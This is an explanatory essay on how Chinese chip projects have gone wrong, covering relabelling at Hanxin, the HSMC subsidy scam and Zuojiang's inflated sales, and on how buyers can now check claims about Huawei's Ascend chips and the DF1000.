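The Chinese chip projects that have gone wrong since Hanxin have done so in different ways. Chen Jin relabelled a foreign chip. Later companies have taken public money for a factory that could not work, exaggerated how good or how popular a product was, or let a chip with foreign parts pass as Chinese. A check that catches one of these can miss the others. For example, a teardown would have exposed Hanxin 1 but not HSMC, the failed Wuhan factory, which never made a chip.

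### Relabelling a foreign chip

Hanxin 1 is still the best documented case of relabelling, but the same fraud would be harder with an AI chip. Chen built the demonstration himself, so nobody else had to get the chip working. A computer can electronically identify an Nvidia processor plugged into it, and the processor needs driver software written for it. Someone who sanded the name off the case would still have to hide the chip's identity from the customer's engineers.

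Passing off an Nvidia chip as Chinese would also make little commercial sense while US export rules keep Nvidia's best chips scarce in China, because most buyers would pay more for the chip under its real name. The exception is a customer who has to buy Chinese chips. The risk is hypothetical, but a remote demonstration might fool such a customer, since someone using an AI model over the internet can't see which chip is running it.

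### The Wuhan factory

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, shows how a company can collect subsidies for a project that has no chance of working. The fullest account is 36Kr's investigation, in Boyd's translation. The man who came up with the project called himself Cao Shan and carried business cards identifying him as a vice-president of TSMC, which had no employee of that name. His real name was Bao Enbao, and he had only a primary school education. After failing to interest several other cities, he and two partners reached a deal with Wuhan's Dongxihu district in November 2017. Their company took 90 percent of HSMC and promised 1.8 billion yuan, and the district took 10 percent for 200 million. The district put in its money, but the partners had still paid nothing.

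HSMC planned to invest more than 130 billion yuan, about $20 billion, and to start with 14-nanometre chips, then move to 7. Smaller numbers generally mean more densely packed transistors and a harder process, so a new factory normally starts with something easier. When an employee asked about this, Bao answered that a 65-nanometre factory would be worth 8 billion yuan and a 14-nanometre one 120 billion. The higher valuation gave him good reason to prefer the 14-nanometre plan, even though it could not work.

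By January 2019 the project had received 6.5 billion yuan, and by March it was receiving about 1.5 billion a month, all of it from the district, according to 36Kr. HSMC's bosses had several ways of extracting money. Building work attracts subsidies, and contractors usually pay a large deposit to guarantee its quality. In May 2019 the main contractor, Torch, paid HSMC 435 million yuan, although HSMC would normally be expected to pay Torch. Insiders said that Torch had guaranteed a loan and passed the cash to HSMC in return for a promise of extra interest. A consulting firm run by one boss's younger brother hired engineers to make slides about the technology of companies they had worked for, then sold the slides to HSMC. The factory was a copy of an old TSMC plant, and its ceiling was too low for the lithography machine, which prints circuits onto the silicon.

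The district's officials had watched a neighbouring district back a memory chip maker that succeeded, and wanted a success of their own. HSMC's bosses encouraged rumours that they had relatives in high places while pretending to deny them. In 2019 they gained some real credibility by hiring Chiang Shang-yi, who had led research at TSMC. The Dutch company ASML sold HSMC an advanced lithography machine because of his reputation, and its assessors called his team the best they had seen in mainland China. But the district had already paid in billions by the time Chiang arrived that summer, so his reputation can't explain why officials first believed in HSMC, though it may explain why they kept believing.

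In January 2020, a month after a ceremony to welcome its lithography machine, HSMC mortgaged the unused machine for 580 million yuan. Two days later, unpaid construction workers stormed the district's offices. Chiang left in July, the project collapsed, and the last employees lost their jobs in February 2021. The loss was probably several billion yuan, much of it public money. Boyd's translation refers to a hundred-billion-yuan scam, but most of that sum was only planned. HSMC's collapse is a good reason to doubt factories that have not opened, but not chips that customers already use.

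### Zuojiang and its 400 chips

Beijing Zuojiang Technology, which made network security equipment, did have a chip, a data processing unit (DPU) called the NE6000 that it released in December 2022. A DPU moves and filters data inside a data centre so that the main processors are free for computing. It does not train or run AI models, but investors treated Zuojiang as an AI stock. According to an article on the brokerage site moomoo, the company called the NE6000 the first fully Chinese DPU and said it was designed to compete with Nvidia's BlueField-2, by then a generation old. Zuojiang's shares rose from about 35 yuan in April 2022 to almost 300 in July 2023, which made the company worth about 30 billion yuan. The Wire China (2024) gives the peak value as 300 billion yuan, which is ten times too high for the number of shares.

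Hardly anyone was using the chip. The China Securities Regulatory Commission opened an investigation in November 2023. Early the next year, the regulator called Zuojiang's 2023 disclosures "seriously untrue" and said it suspected significant fraud, as Deng reported in *China’s securities regulator raises suspicion of financial fraud*. The first violation listed in its penalty decision, which 左江科技 (2025) reproduced in a stock exchange filing, involves a contract from December 2022. A Zuojiang subsidiary agreed to sell 400 chips to Haotian Xuhui, a Beijing distributor, for 12.61 million yuan, or about 31,500 yuan each. Accountants checked on the company that had bought the chips from Haotian Xuhui and found that 370 were in its warehouse and ten had been used for research, moomoo reports.

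Zuojiang needed the revenue because the exchange had warned that it might delist the company for making losses on annual sales below 100 million yuan. A second contract, for network cards worth 51 million yuan, depended on a data centre project where a journalist found weeds and no sign of construction.

This evidence concerns sales and does not settle whether the NE6000 could match BlueField-2. The exchange could delist the company without settling that question or waiting for proof of fraud. Beijing Zuojiang Technology's *Announcement on the Termination of Company Stock Listing and Delisting* (2024) gives losses and low revenue as the grounds for removing the shares that July, months before the penalty. Jiang's *Once high-flying Chinese chip firm to delist from Shenzhen* reports that the shares had closed at 6.94 yuan in April.

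### Foreign parts in Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend chips work and sell in large numbers, but it is less clear how Chinese they are. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that TSMC had made the die, the silicon that does the computing, in an Ascend 910B. In 2025 it found TSMC dies in the newer 910C, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American export rules, and the dies seem to have reached Huawei through another company's orders.

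Huawei's use of foreign suppliers is very different from sanding Motorola's name off a chip. Huawei designed the processor and had a foundry make it, as Nvidia does. But foreign governments can cut off its access to a Taiwanese foundry or Korean memory, a risk the self-reliance drive is supposed to remove. The teardowns covered only samples of older models, and Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use memory it had developed itself.

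Whether a 910C counts as Chinese depends on the definition, and Ding shows that the official definitions help little. When someone at a 2006 conference asked a senior official from the Ministry of Science and Technology what indigenous innovation meant, he replied that the best translation was just "innovation". China's best-known chip target was to make 70 percent of the chips it used by 2025. Ding points out that this target counted the output of Chinese factories owned by Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. A chip from one of Samsung's factories in China would therefore count towards it, but an Ascend die designed by a Chinese team and made in Taiwan would not.

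Ding also doubts that the target measures independence. The United States had 11 percent of the world's chip manufacturing capacity in 2019 but bought 25 percent of the chips, so it would fail too. SMIC, which China relies on to replace TSMC, is hard to classify because an American citizen founded it, mostly Taiwanese engineers ran it, and Silicon Valley investors helped fund it. A more useful measure would list who designed a chip, who made its dies and memory, and whether a Chinese supplier could replace each of them.

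### The checks in 2003 and in 2026

The Hanxin fraud got as far as it did because no outsider had to use the chip. A leading Chinese AI chip must now withstand scrutiny from many more people.

| Check | Hanxin 1 in 2003 | A leading Chinese AI chip in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume customers | Orders that the company announced itself | Hundreds of thousands of chips shipped |
| Public workloads | An MP3 player that Chen built | Open AI models that any buyer can run |
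| Software | Chen's own development tools | Programs that customers wrote for other chips |
| Teardowns | None, as the chip was not on sale | Analysts have opened several Huawei chips |
| Stock exchange disclosure | None | Audited accounts from listed makers such as Cambricon, but not from Huawei |

The largest change is in sales. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44 percent. Huawei had 28 percent of the market, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 7, Cambricon 5, Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. These five largest Chinese makers had 47 percent in total, and smaller ones add to that. Levi Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026)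 put the Chinese share above half in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that the company had about 95 percent before the export controls.

Nobody could fill orders on this scale with a few relabelled samples. But the figures are limited evidence of quality or independence. IDC counted chips rather than computing power, and it grouped them by brand, so an Ascend with a Taiwanese die still counts towards Huawei's share.

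Buyers can test performance themselves by running an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 on a Chinese chip and on an Nvidia one, then comparing the answers and the speed. In June 2025 engineers from Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow published results for that model on a system built from 384 Ascend 910C chips. Each chip generated about 1,900 tokens (words or parts of words) a second while serving many users at once. These are the seller's own measurements and are well over a year old, but any customer with the same system can repeat them.

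Software makes the test harder to pass. Ding cites a 2021 survey of computer vision students and researchers. Over 70 percent of those employed in the field used PyTorch, an American programming framework, and only 6.5 percent had used a Chinese one. A Chinese chip that runs PyTorch programs badly will lose customers even if its circuits are fast.

Stock exchange disclosure is a slower check. In October 2026 the securities regulator fined four people a total of 28 million yuan over the display maker Qingyue (清越科技), as reported in 每日经济新闻's *证监会对清越科技欺诈发行及信息披露违法案作出处罚 4名责任人合计罚款2800万元* (2026). Qingyue had inflated its profits before its share offering, partly with fake chip sales. For the first half of 2022, the invented profit was 132 percent of the total profit it reported, so it had actually made a loss. The penalty came more than four years later. The regulator acted faster against S2C, a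 chip company, fining it 16.5 million yuan in 2024 for overstating its 2020 results in a listing prospectus, as Jiang reported. S2C never sold shares to the public. This kind of enforcement would not help a buyer of Huawei's chips, because Huawei is not listed.

### Customers who have to buy Chinese

Sales are better evidence of a chip's quality when customers are free to buy something else. AP reported that by the time the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips instead. Huawei's growth reflects the quality of its chips, but also political pressure and Nvidia's restricted supply, and market shares don't show how much each contributed. Ding gives an older sign that state ownership affects purchasing. Inspur, China's leading server maker, supplied 56 percent of the companies owned by the central government but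 only 31 percent of the country's 500 largest companies.

Levi Li reported that Nvidia still led in the most demanding work, training the most advanced models. That suggests customers can tell the difference between chips when it matters enough to them. They may not always have the choice, because analysts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese makers to take nearly the whole market, which would leave buyers few new foreign chips to compare with domestic ones.

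Production costs are even harder for outsiders to check. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC made with its new N+3 process. The phone chip works, but TechInsights does not expect the process to be viable for AI chips in data centres, because they are much larger and too many would come out faulty. A simple model shows why size matters so much. If fatal defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of chips that work is

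Y = e^(−A·D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 74 percent of phone chips measuring one square centimetre would work, but only 17 percent of AI chips measuring six. The defect rate here is only an illustration.

A teardown of a working chip can't show how many defective ones the factory threw away. With enough subsidy, a foundry could sell good AI chips at a loss for years without its customers noticing. TechInsights thinks China might keep developing N+3 out of national pride even if it never succeeds commercially, but that would be expensive rather than fraudulent.

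### The DF1000's untested claim

In July 2026 the Shanghai start-up Dongfang Suanxin presented an AI chip called the DF1000. According to the headline of ITBear科技资讯's *东方算芯DF1000亮相* (2026), the chip achieves 4-nanometre performance with a 14-nanometre process. If that is right, Chinese companies could manage without some of the advanced manufacturing that Washington restricts. The start-up has money from state funds and large technology companies. Ann Cao's *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* (2026) notes that its head, Wei Shaojun, is also vice-president of the national chip industry association. His position lends the claim some authority, but the claim would still need testing.

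The idea behind the chip is reasonable. The DF1000 stacks its memory vertically and close to the computing cores, so data has less far to travel (Wency Chen, *Nvidia's future challenger?*, 2026). This matters because a chip generating text for a single user has to read much of the model's stored data for every token. The company says the DF1000 can read 6.4 terabytes a second, enough to read a 50-gigabyte model 128 times a second. Nvidia's figure for the H200 is 4.8 terabytes a second, or 96 times. *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (Read, 2026) also reports the claim to beat the H200 on this measure.

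The H200 is much faster at arithmetic, however. Dongfang Suanxin claims the DF1000 performs 520 trillion operations a second in BF16, a number format common in AI training, while Nvidia's figure for the H200 is about 990 trillion. So the DF1000 might beat the H200 at some memory-heavy tasks and still fall far behind it in training. The claim of "4-nanometre performance" could be true or false depending on the task, because nanometres describe how a factory makes a chip, not how fast it runs.

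All the DF1000 figures come from the company. At the launch, it said the chip was ready for mass production and would start shipping by the end of the year, so customers could not yet check the figures. This is normal for a new chip and is not a sign of fraud. Once the chip is on sale, a buyer could test most of the claim by running the same open model on a DF1000 and an H200.
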